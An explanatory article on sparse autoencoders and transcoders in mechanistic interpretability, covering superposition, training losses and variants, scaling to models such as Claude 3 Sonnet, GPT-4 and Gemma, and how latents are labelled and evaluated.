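# Sparse autoencoders and how interpretability could support alignment proposals

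## Why the inside of a neural network is hard to read

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active parts, many of which people can name. Researchers apply the technique mostly to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from the computations inside it. Much of the interest comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, because several alignment proposals depend on being able to look inside a model and recognise what is there.

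A developer can record every number in a running network, silence any part of it and repeat the run at will, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Yet, as Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explained in 2023, people know the exact arithmetic of a trained network and still do not know why it produces the behaviour they see. The network's internal organisation comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of parameters step by step, rather than from a human design. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, borrows a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah and describes such systems as "grown more than they are built".

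### From a sentence to activations

Most language models are transformers, and the path a text takes through one is easy to follow. Given the sentence *The boat reached the bank*, the model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, we assume each word is one token. The model then looks up a fixed vector for each token. A vector is a list of numbers, which one can also picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. At this stage, *bank* has the same vector as it would in a sentence about loans.

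The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and so can bring something about *boat* to the position of *bank*. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately and transforms what has arrived there. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one:

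h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector for one token after layer ℓ. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow the equation back to the start and write the vector at any depth as the original lookup plus everything the layers have added so far, leaving out a rescaling step. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and writes to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at *bank* into a probability for each possible next token.

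An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token, treated as a vector. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In a model with fifty layers and ten thousand dimensions, a five-token phrase produces 2.5 million numbers in the residual stream alone. If the phrase mentions a river bank, some of these numbers presumably encode that meaning of "bank" by the middle of the model, but it is hard to tell which ones.

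### Single neurons are poor units

The obvious first step in interpreting a neural network is to study its individual neurons. An MLP consists of many neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Studying individual neurons had some success in image models, where researchers found neurons that respond to curves, wheels and cars.

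Interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a deliberately small transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one thing monosemantic. Image models have polysemantic neurons too, including a well-known one that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. An observer learns very little from knowing that a polysemantic neuron is active.

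The reverse problem is at least as bad. A model can clearly represent a property that no single neuron stands for. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a combination of neurons that tracks Arabic script. They then checked the twenty texts that most strongly activated each of the 512 neurons, and found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. The combination drew appreciably on 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlated with it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who inspected the model one neuron at a time would have concluded that it had no specific representation of Arabic.

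The residual stream has no neurons to inspect. One could rotate the whole space and adjust every layer's weights to match, and the model would behave identically even though every number in the stream had changed. There is therefore no reason to expect the separate coordinates to mean anything. Looking at larger parts of the architecture doesn't help much either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, are also polysemantic, and that whole layers are too coarse.

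### Features as directions

If single neurons will not serve, combinations of them might. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "this bank belongs to a river". Most work in the field supposes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation x is then roughly a weighted sum,

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

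where each d is the direction of one feature and each a is the strength with which that feature is present. At *bank* in the example, the riverside direction would have a large weight and the finance direction a weight near zero. To read a strength back, one multiplies x and the direction entry by entry and adds up the products, an operation called the inner product. A monosemantic neuron is the special case in which the direction happens to lie along one axis.

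The best-known evidence that networks represent features as directions is older than transformers. In the vectors that earlier language systems assigned to words, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*, as though gender and royalty each had a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds an argument based on how networks are built. Every layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so a later neuron can detect a feature in one step if the feature is a direction, whereas a feature stored in a more complicated form would take several steps to detect.

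*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong claim, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Days of the week are a standard counterexample to the strong claim, since transformers arrange them in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" but accepts that directions approximate many features well enough to use. Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They also caution that a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request may be only one of the ways the model represents refusal, or may capture only part of it. A method that searches only for directions will therefore probably miss some of what a model represents and find other parts only in fragments.

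Researchers use the word "feature" constantly, but its meaning is not fully settled. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with one they called slightly circular, which defines a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfactory formal definition.

### Superposition

If a network had no more features than dimensions, each feature could have a direction at right angles to all the others, so the features wouldn't interfere with each other and their directions would be easy to find. A model of human language presumably needs far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store the extra features as directions that overlap slightly, and that this works because most features are sparse, meaning they are absent most of the time. Arabic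 script, for example, made up 0.13 per cent of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their model.

The 2022 toy-model work shows the mechanism in a network small enough to draw. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the feature vector x into a shorter vector h and then restore it:

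h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights whose columns are the directions of the features, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a constant that training can adjust. The training penalised errors on some features more heavily than on others. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The same pattern appeared with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 in 20. A version without the ReLU only ever stored as many features as it had dimensions.

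The pentagon arrangement also produces false signals, called interference. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, the inner product with its neighbour's direction is 0.31, even though the neighbour is absent. A slightly negative b pushes this value below zero, and the ReLU then removes it. But if two features are active together and a third lies between them, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along the third. The activation is then the same as if the third feature alone were active at strength 0.62. If features are seldom active together, such errors are rare, and storing five features with occasional errors is better than storing two perfectly.

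A high-dimensional space can store far more features than it has dimensions, provided few are active at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) showed that a layer can store m features, with at most k active at once, in on the order of k² log m dimensions and still allow an inner product to read each feature to within a small error ε. Randomly chosen directions work if there are enough dimensions that any two overlap by less than ε/k, because k active features together then disturb a reading by no more than ε. Since the number of dimensions depends on the logarithm of m, squaring the number of stored features only doubles the dimensions required, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples them. Garg and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement does much better if features are read with inner products. More elaborate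 decoding methods need only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so the simplest tools may be unable to read some of what an activation contains.

In their analysis, the direction that a model adds to the activation when a feature is present need not be the best direction for reading that feature, so a feature may not have a single direction to find. A good reading direction has to be nearly at right angles to the directions added for other features, which is possible even when those added directions overlap a good deal with one another.

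These results show that networks have room for superposition, and that small networks use it when training rewards them for doing so. Whether large language models do the same remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they look, because training can produce them without superposition. Bricken and colleagues showed this with a model of one neuron that can only be on or off. Four equally common, mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly and guesses among three tokens in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The second loss is lower, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

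The toy model's features occurred independently of one another, unlike those of real text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when features tend to occur together, their overlap can strengthen the signal instead of corrupting it, and that networks trained on such data arrange related features in clusters and circles like those in real language models. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe a further problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. If two layers both hold features in superposition, the connections between those features also pick up noise, so even a perfect list of features would come with many meaningless links. Their note is preliminary, but they suspect that this noise may be the main obstacle to explaining a model as a whole.

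If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers have to recover more directions than there are dimensions. The design of older statistical methods such as principal component analysis rules this out, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

### What one can do with a direction

Researchers use three methods throughout this work. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether *bank* means a riverside or a lender. Ablation means removing a component or a direction to see what changes. Steering means adding or strengthening a direction in the activations to change what the model does.

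A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but it generally doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Testing this requires an intervention. When Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic-script direction, the small model became worse at predicting Arabic characters and, in one example, better at predicting a full stop. The most famous case of steering is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model in which researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Amodei, the model then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

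### The hope

In September 2023 a group of independent researchers announced *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, which applied the method to two small public models. The group also discussed what it called enumerative safety, which would mean understanding everything a model computes well enough to guarantee that it cannot, for example, deceive. It considered that prospect remote. That same month one member, Logan Riggs, listed nearer-term uses in *Sparse Autoencoders* and called his thoughts on them half-baked. He reasoned that if ordinary inputs activate features A, B and C, and strange ones activate B, C and D, the difference might help detect anomalies. He also suggested that if features led researchers to a search process inside a model, the researchers might be able to retarget it. Finally, he wanted to look for features of truth and deception,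 which bear on the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Each of these proposals amounts to a question about the model that we would rather answer from its activations than from its own text. For eliciting latent knowledge, the question is what the model knows about a case but people cannot check for themselves. For mechanistic anomaly detection, it is whether the model reached its answer by the same internal process it uses on inputs we trust. For retargeting the search, it is what the model's search is aimed at and where we would have to write in a different goal.

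## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Researchers can record an activation, but they don't know which feature directions add up to it or how much weight each one has. A sparse autoencoder estimates both from a very large number of unlabeled examples.

### Encoding, decoding and the loss

Researchers first choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. They freeze the model, run ordinary text through it and record the activation h at every token. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activations from their one-layer model. The data need little preparation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes shuffling the activations and multiplying them all by one constant. The scaling lets settings chosen for one model carry over to another.

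The encoder turns h into a code z, which has one entry for each latent:

z = f(h) = ReLU(Eh + c)

E is a table of weights with one row per latent, and c is a list of constants. For each latent, the encoder takes the inner product of h with that latent's row, adds the constant and replaces a negative result with zero. If the result is above zero, the latent is active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

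ĥ = b + Dz

The columns of D are the dictionary, with one direction for each latent, and b is a fixed vector that recentres the data. Each latent therefore has two vectors, a row of E for reading and a column of D for writing back. Training can make these vectors differ. This is useful because Garg and colleagues showed that the best direction for reading a feature need not be the one the model adds.

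Training adjusts E, c, D and b in small steps to lower the average of this loss:

L = ‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term, the squared reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between h and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, also called the L1 penalty, whose weight λ researchers set in advance.

Training on either term alone gives a useless result. Without the sparsity penalty, the autoencoder could copy h perfectly by giving every dimension two latents, one for positive values and one for negative, but this would explain nothing. The best code without the reconstruction term is all zeros. Together, the terms favour a dictionary in which a few directions are enough to reconstruct a typical activation. Researchers hope that the model uses these same directions, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues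 (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, therefore treat whether an autoencoder recovers the model's real structure as a separate question from how low the loss falls.

Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but they penalise the sum of the latents' strengths instead. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the number unchanged, so the number gives training no slope to follow. The sum does provide a slope, but the autoencoder can reduce the sum without using fewer latents. If it halves every entry of z and doubles the length of every column of D, the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty drops by half. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each column at 1. Anthropic later let the lengths vary and multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its column, which its researchers considered their most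 important change to the training method.

### Why the dictionary is wider than the activation

If the model stores features in superposition, the dictionary needs more directions than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues therefore tried dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents for the 512 neurons they studied, and focused on one with 4,096.

The extra width makes the problem harder. A long list of numbers generally can't be recovered from a shorter one, because many long lists produce the same short list. Compressed sensing relies on the fact that recovery becomes possible if most entries in the long list are zero, although finding the sparsest answer exactly is computationally intractable.

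Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful dictionary learning methods before they settled on a sparse autoencoder, which scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a method that searches at length for the best code could find features in an activation that the model can't use, because the model has only simple layers. An autoencoder's encoder is about as simple as an MLP layer. However, a single pass through the encoder can miss a better code that a search would find.

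### An example in two dimensions

Take a dictionary of three directions, each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The inner product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. In this example, b and c are zero, and the encoder takes the inner product of its input with each of the same three directions and sets negative results to zero.

Suppose the activation is h = 2·d2. The inner products are −1, 2 and −1, so the code is (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns 2·d2, which reconstructs h exactly.

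Other codes give the same reconstruction. Because the three directions add up to zero, raising all three strengths by the same amount doesn't change the result, so (1, 3, 1) and (5, 7, 5) also decode to 2·d2. The sparsity penalty selects (0, 2, 0) because its entries add up to 2, while those of the other two codes add up to 5 and 17.

Suppose two features are present and h = d1 + d2. The right code is (1, 1, 0). The inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns an arrow half as long as h. This is also interference, but because the overlap is negative, each present feature weakens the reading of the other instead of producing a signal for an absent feature.

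Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case but break the first, since 2·d2 would then give (0, 4, 0). A better fix is to tilt the reading direction of latent 1 until it is at right angles to d2, and that of latent 2 until it is at right angles to d1. The encoder then gives the correct values for d1 + d2, but for d1 + d3 it returns zero for latent 1. To get both pairs right, latent 1 would need a reading direction at right angles to both d2 and d3, and no such direction exists in two dimensions. In thousands of dimensions, a reading direction can be at right angles to many more dictionary directions, but not to all the others in a very wide dictionary. Training can place the remaining errors on combinations that rarely occur.

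The penalty causes an error of its own, even when a single latent is active. Return to h = 2·d2 and set λ to 0.4. If latent 2 takes the value z and the others stay at zero, the loss is

(2 − z)² + 0.4z

At the correct value, z = 2, the loss is 0.8. The loss reaches its minimum at z = 1.8, where the slope −2(2 − z) + 0.4 is zero and the loss is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. Training therefore pushes the strength to a value 10 per cent too low, an effect researchers call shrinkage. In this simple case the penalty lowers every strength by λ/2, which is 0.2 here, so a feature with a correct strength of 0.2 or less disappears from the code.

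### Measuring the result

Researchers usually measure sparsity by the average number of active latents per token, written as L0. For accuracy, they report the variance explained, which is 100 per cent when the reconstruction is perfect. It equals one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation.

Variance explained treats all errors of the same size alike, though some may affect the model's output a great deal and others not at all. Researchers therefore also replace the true activation with the reconstruction as the model runs, and measure how much this increases the model's loss in predicting the next token. Many papers convert the increase into a percentage called loss recovered, which is 100 for the true activation and 0 for a vector of zeros. If the loss is 2.0 with the true activation, 2.4 with the reconstruction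 and 10 with zeros, the loss recovered is 95 per cent.

Anthropic's 2024 update shows the trade-off in results for small models. The autoencoders in the table all have 131,072 latents and differ only in the part of the model they were trained on and the weight of the penalty.

| Activations from | λ | Active latents per token | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP of a one-layer model | 2 | 99.6 | 0.03 | 98.3% |
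| | 5 | 38.7 | 0.07 | 96.4% |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 0.13 | 91.4% |
| Residual stream of a four-layer model | 2 | 81.6 | 0.10 | 95.7% |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 0.16 | 90.4% |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 0.25 | 83.9% |

Loss recovered can greatly overstate an autoencoder's quality, because it uses zeroing the residual stream as its baseline, and that harms predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports an autoencoder trained on OpenAI's GPT-4 that recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss. The paper proposes a more informative measure, which is how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction spliced in. For this autoencoder, the answer was about 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

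Even perfect reconstruction and sparsity scores would not show that an autoencoder is useful for interpretability. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything exactly by giving each possible activation its own latent. Researchers would learn nothing from it because it would only be a lookup table.

### What the variants repair

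Most later designs keep the encoder, the decoder and the reconstruction term, and change how the autoencoder decides which latents are active.

The gated sparse autoencoder is designed to address shrinkage. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) observed that the ReLU encoder both detects which features are present and estimates their strengths. Only detection needs the penalty. Their encoder has a gate that switches each latent on or off and a separate path that estimates its strength, and the penalty applies only to the gate. In the example above, the gate would detect d2 and the other path could return 2 instead of 1.8. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. The gate needs an additional loss term because an on/off switch provides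 no useful gradient for training, and this adds up to 50 per cent more computation to each training step.

JumpReLU autoencoders get a similar effect with a smaller change. Suppose a latent's reading is about 2 when its feature is present and, because of interference, about 0.3 when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU keeps the false 0.3. Lowering the constant c by 0.5 removes it but also reduces the true 2 to 1.5. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets readings below it to zero and leaves readings above it unchanged. A threshold of 0.5, for example, would turn the 0.3 into 0 and leave the 2 as it is.

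The threshold let Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalise the number of active latents directly. Although this count has no slope for any single activation, its average over many activations does, because raising a threshold slightly switches off the few readings just above it. The training procedure estimates this slope from readings close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than gated autoencoders at equal sparsity, and at least as well as the TopK design described next. Fewer than 0.06 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be hard to interpret.

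With either of these designs, a researcher who wants, say, 32 active latents per token has to find the right λ by trial and error. TopK autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues adapted from work published in 2013, drop the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the reconstruction error. Removing the penalty should prevent shrinkage. To test this, Gao and colleagues took trained autoencoders, kept the same latents active on each token and recalculated their strengths to give the best reconstruction. The strengths rose on average in ReLU autoencoders, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down, but showed no such bias in TopK autoencoders. The recalculated strengths closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so the penalty had apparently also led the ReLU autoencoders to worse directions or worse choices of latents.

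TopK has the opposite fault of being too rigid, since it uses k latents for every token, however little there is to describe. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token. With a batch of 4,096 activations and k = 32, the encoder keeps the 131,072 largest readings in the batch. Some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80. The marker that opens a text, which carries little information, used very few. The finished autoencoder uses a fixed threshold instead, so that a token's readings don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

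BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU on Gemma at every sparsity tested, but its reconstructions raised the model's loss by less than JumpReLU's only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. Nobody knows the right k for a real language model, though the choice of k may matter more than the choice between such designs. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of the 128 known directions in artificial data at k = 20, but 23.4 per cent at k = 50.

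Matryoshka autoencoders, named after nested Russian dolls, address a problem that gets worse as the dictionary gets wider. Suppose the model represents a comma as the sum of two perpendicular directions, one for punctuation and one for commas, each with strength 1. If the dictionary has a latent for each direction, both are active and the penalty is 2. If it instead has one latent for the combined direction, the penalty is only about 1.4. The sparsity penalty therefore favors a punctuation latent that doesn't activate on commas, an effect called absorption.

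Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) address this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* by training several nested dictionaries, the largest with 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes, and the loss was the sum of all five errors. The early latents therefore had to represent commas even if a later latent specialised in them. At 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. Variance explained fell from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. The trade-off looks worthwhile for anyone who wants to use the latents. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a new training run may still produce different latents.

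### Transcoders

All these designs copy an activation. They can show what the residual stream contains before and after an MLP, but they leave the MLP's own computation as opaque as before. A transcoder imitates that computation. It has the same encoder, code and decoder, but it receives the MLP's input and has to produce the MLP's output:

L = ‖MLP(h) − (b + Dz)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The result is a much wider substitute for the MLP in which only a few units are active at a time.

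Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted to trace how latents in one layer affect latents in later ones. With ordinary sparse autoencoders, the effect passes through the neurons of an MLP and changes with every input. A researcher may find that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one sentence, without learning whether it does so in others or whether English surnames would have the same effect. Between two transcoder latents, the direct contribution is a simple product:

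strength of the earlier latent × (its writing direction · the later latent's reading direction)

The strength depends on the text, but the part in brackets depends only on the weights, so researchers can calculate it once for all inputs. They can also compare a latent's reading direction with the model's initial vector for every token, without running the model on any text. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, the best matches included *owsky*, *chenko* and *kowski*, which suggests that the latent responds to Polish and similar surnames.

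This convenience seems to make the latents little or no harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder latents with 50 from a sparse autoencoder and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the autoencoder's. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) notes that plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct less accurately, however. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) addressed this with the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output. This path handles the part of the MLP's computation that is a weighted sum, so the latents have to explain only the rest.

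*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with sparse autoencoders on a model whose MLP outputs are, by construction, sparse sums of known directions. The transcoder did better on every measure and in every configuration, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions. This is surprising because the transcoder has the harder task. It must predict the MLP's output from its input, while the autoencoder is given the output it has to reproduce. A possible reason is that the input indicates which parts of the MLP should respond, while the output gives only their sum. It is less certain how large the advantage is in ordinary models, which aren't designed to be sparse.

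### From hundreds of neurons to millions of latents

As Gao and colleagues recount, Olshausen and Field proposed in 1996 to learn a large dictionary from data, so that a few of its entries could describe each example. The approach became influential in image processing. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried using sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. They tested the method on artificial data with 512 known directions in 256 dimensions and recovered the directions well, but their results on a language model with 31 million parameters were much less clear.

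Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and colleagues produced more convincing results in the autumn of 2023, as did Bricken and colleagues with their 4,096 latents. Both groups worked with small models, and it was still unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations. About two weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an autoencoder for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens.

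These dictionary sizes are misleading, because many latents in a wide dictionary die during training. A latent that is never active contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training doesn't change it and it stays inactive. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, 2 per cent of the latents in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which leaves about 12 million live latents out of 34 million.

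Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents died when they took no precautions. To prevent this, they set each latent's reading direction equal to its writing direction at the start of training. They also added a loss term that updates the dead latents by training them to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. With these changes, only 7 per cent of the 16 million latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead, so it had more live latents than the nominally larger dictionary for Claude.

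Both groups found that results improve predictably with more computing power. Templeton and colleagues used this relationship to decide how long to train their largest dictionary. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same accuracy when the number of active latents is fixed. Their curves fit much better when they included an error that remains however wide the dictionary is. They suggest that activations may contain noise or other kinds of structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture. They also conceded that many of the GPT-4 latents were not yet adequately monosemantic.

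Since then, the large public collections have covered more places in a model instead of widening a single dictionary. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind (2024) released in July 2024, contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million latents. Together they cover every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 with autoencoders and skip transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Most of its dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and the widest have about a million, at four depths in each model.

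Gemma Scope 2 combines several of these fixes, using JumpReLU thresholds, Matryoshka training and a penalty that pulls the number of active latents towards a chosen target. For a few dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues added a final round of training that also penalises changes in the model's predictions, to steer the latents towards information that affects those predictions and away from information that only accounts for variance in the activations.

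The collection also includes dictionaries that span several layers, because a model may spread one feature across layers, and separate autoencoders would each find only part of it. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared code, and a cross-layer transcoder does the same for the outputs of their MLPs. A straightforward cross-layer transcoder needs computation proportional to the square of the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest models. Tracing a computation through a model takes less computation with single-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses single-layer transcoders with 163,840 latents each, which Hanna and colleagues trained for the open Qwen-3 models.

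## How a latent is labelled and tested

Training gives each latent two vectors and an index number, but no label. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2023), Logan Riggs worked out what one latent does. He had trained a dictionary on the 2,048 neurons of one MLP in Pythia-70M, a public model with 70 million parameters. To find a latent worth studying, he trained a second dictionary separately and looked for directions that appeared in both. Latent 52 had an almost identical counterpart in the second dictionary.

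### The dollar sign

Riggs ran 500,000 tokens of text through the model and looked at the tokens that activated latent 52 most strongly. They were dollar signs in LaTeX, the typesetting system used for most mathematical papers, where one dollar sign opens a formula and another closes it. The latent activated on the opening signs, at strengths of up to 5, but not on the closing ones. Riggs then deleted earlier tokens one at a time to see which ones affected the activation. In one text, deleting the end of the previous formula lowered it from 5 to 3.5.

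The strongest examples can be misleading, because a latent may respond strongly to one thing and weakly to several others. Riggs therefore also sampled texts from the whole range of activations. Almost all were LaTeX, but one weak activation, at 0.14, was on the dollar sign in front of a 100-billion-dollar tariff. Perhaps the latent distinguishes mathematical dollar signs from monetary ones.

To test this, Riggs wrote his own inputs. Adding the word "sold" immediately cut the activation. He then put each token in the model's vocabulary in front of the words "for all" followed by a dollar sign. The tokens that lowered the activation most were related to money, and those that raised it most were typically ones that end a formula. Finally, he ablated the latent, which changed the model's predictions only for tokens related to LaTeX, making some worse and some better.

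One check didn't support the LaTeX label. When Riggs gave the model single tokens with no context, most of those that strongly activated the latent had no apparent connection with LaTeX. He suspected that such inputs were too unlike ordinary text to be strong evidence.

### Four different claims

It is easy to say that Riggs "found the LaTeX feature", but this could mean several things. In their survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims:

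- **Recovery:** the dictionary contains the structure that is really there.
- **Meaning:** a description of the latent predicts when it is active or what it does.
- **Faithfulness:** an explanation identifies a computation that the model itself uses.
- **Usefulness:** the latents help with some stated task.

None of these guarantees another. For latent 52, the match between the two dictionaries is some evidence of recovery, though two training runs could produce the same error. The evidence about meaning is much stronger, because Riggs tested his description on near misses such as monetary dollar signs. The ablation shows that the direction affects the predictions one would expect, but it doesn't show how the model uses the direction. Riggs didn't test whether the latent was useful for anything.

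### Letting a language model write the label

Nobody can label millions of latents by hand. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a procedure that OpenAI had developed for neurons, in which one language model labels the parts of another. They collected 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and rescaled the latent's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 five of the fragments with the strongest activations, and it wrote a description of the latent. GPT-3.5 then used this description to predict the activation at every token of ten other fragments, half with strong activations and half chosen at random. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

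The first five latents in one of their dictionaries show how much the results vary:

| Label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |

The last label sounds reasonable but has no predictive value. On average, the latents still scored higher than random directions or the results of older statistical methods, although the advantage almost disappeared in the final layer. The scores were also much lower when all the test fragments were random.

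A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source tools, gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Guessing activations mostly catches labels that are too narrow, because the test concentrates on texts in which the latent is active. But Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that such texts make up less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant ones.

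Paulo and colleagues judge a label by how well it separates texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. In the detection test, a language model reads the label and a mixture of texts and picks out the ones that should activate the latent. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in each text are marked, and the language model has to determine whether they are the ones that activate the latent. A label that names the right words but omits the context they need can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. Writing the labels costs about $200 per million latents.

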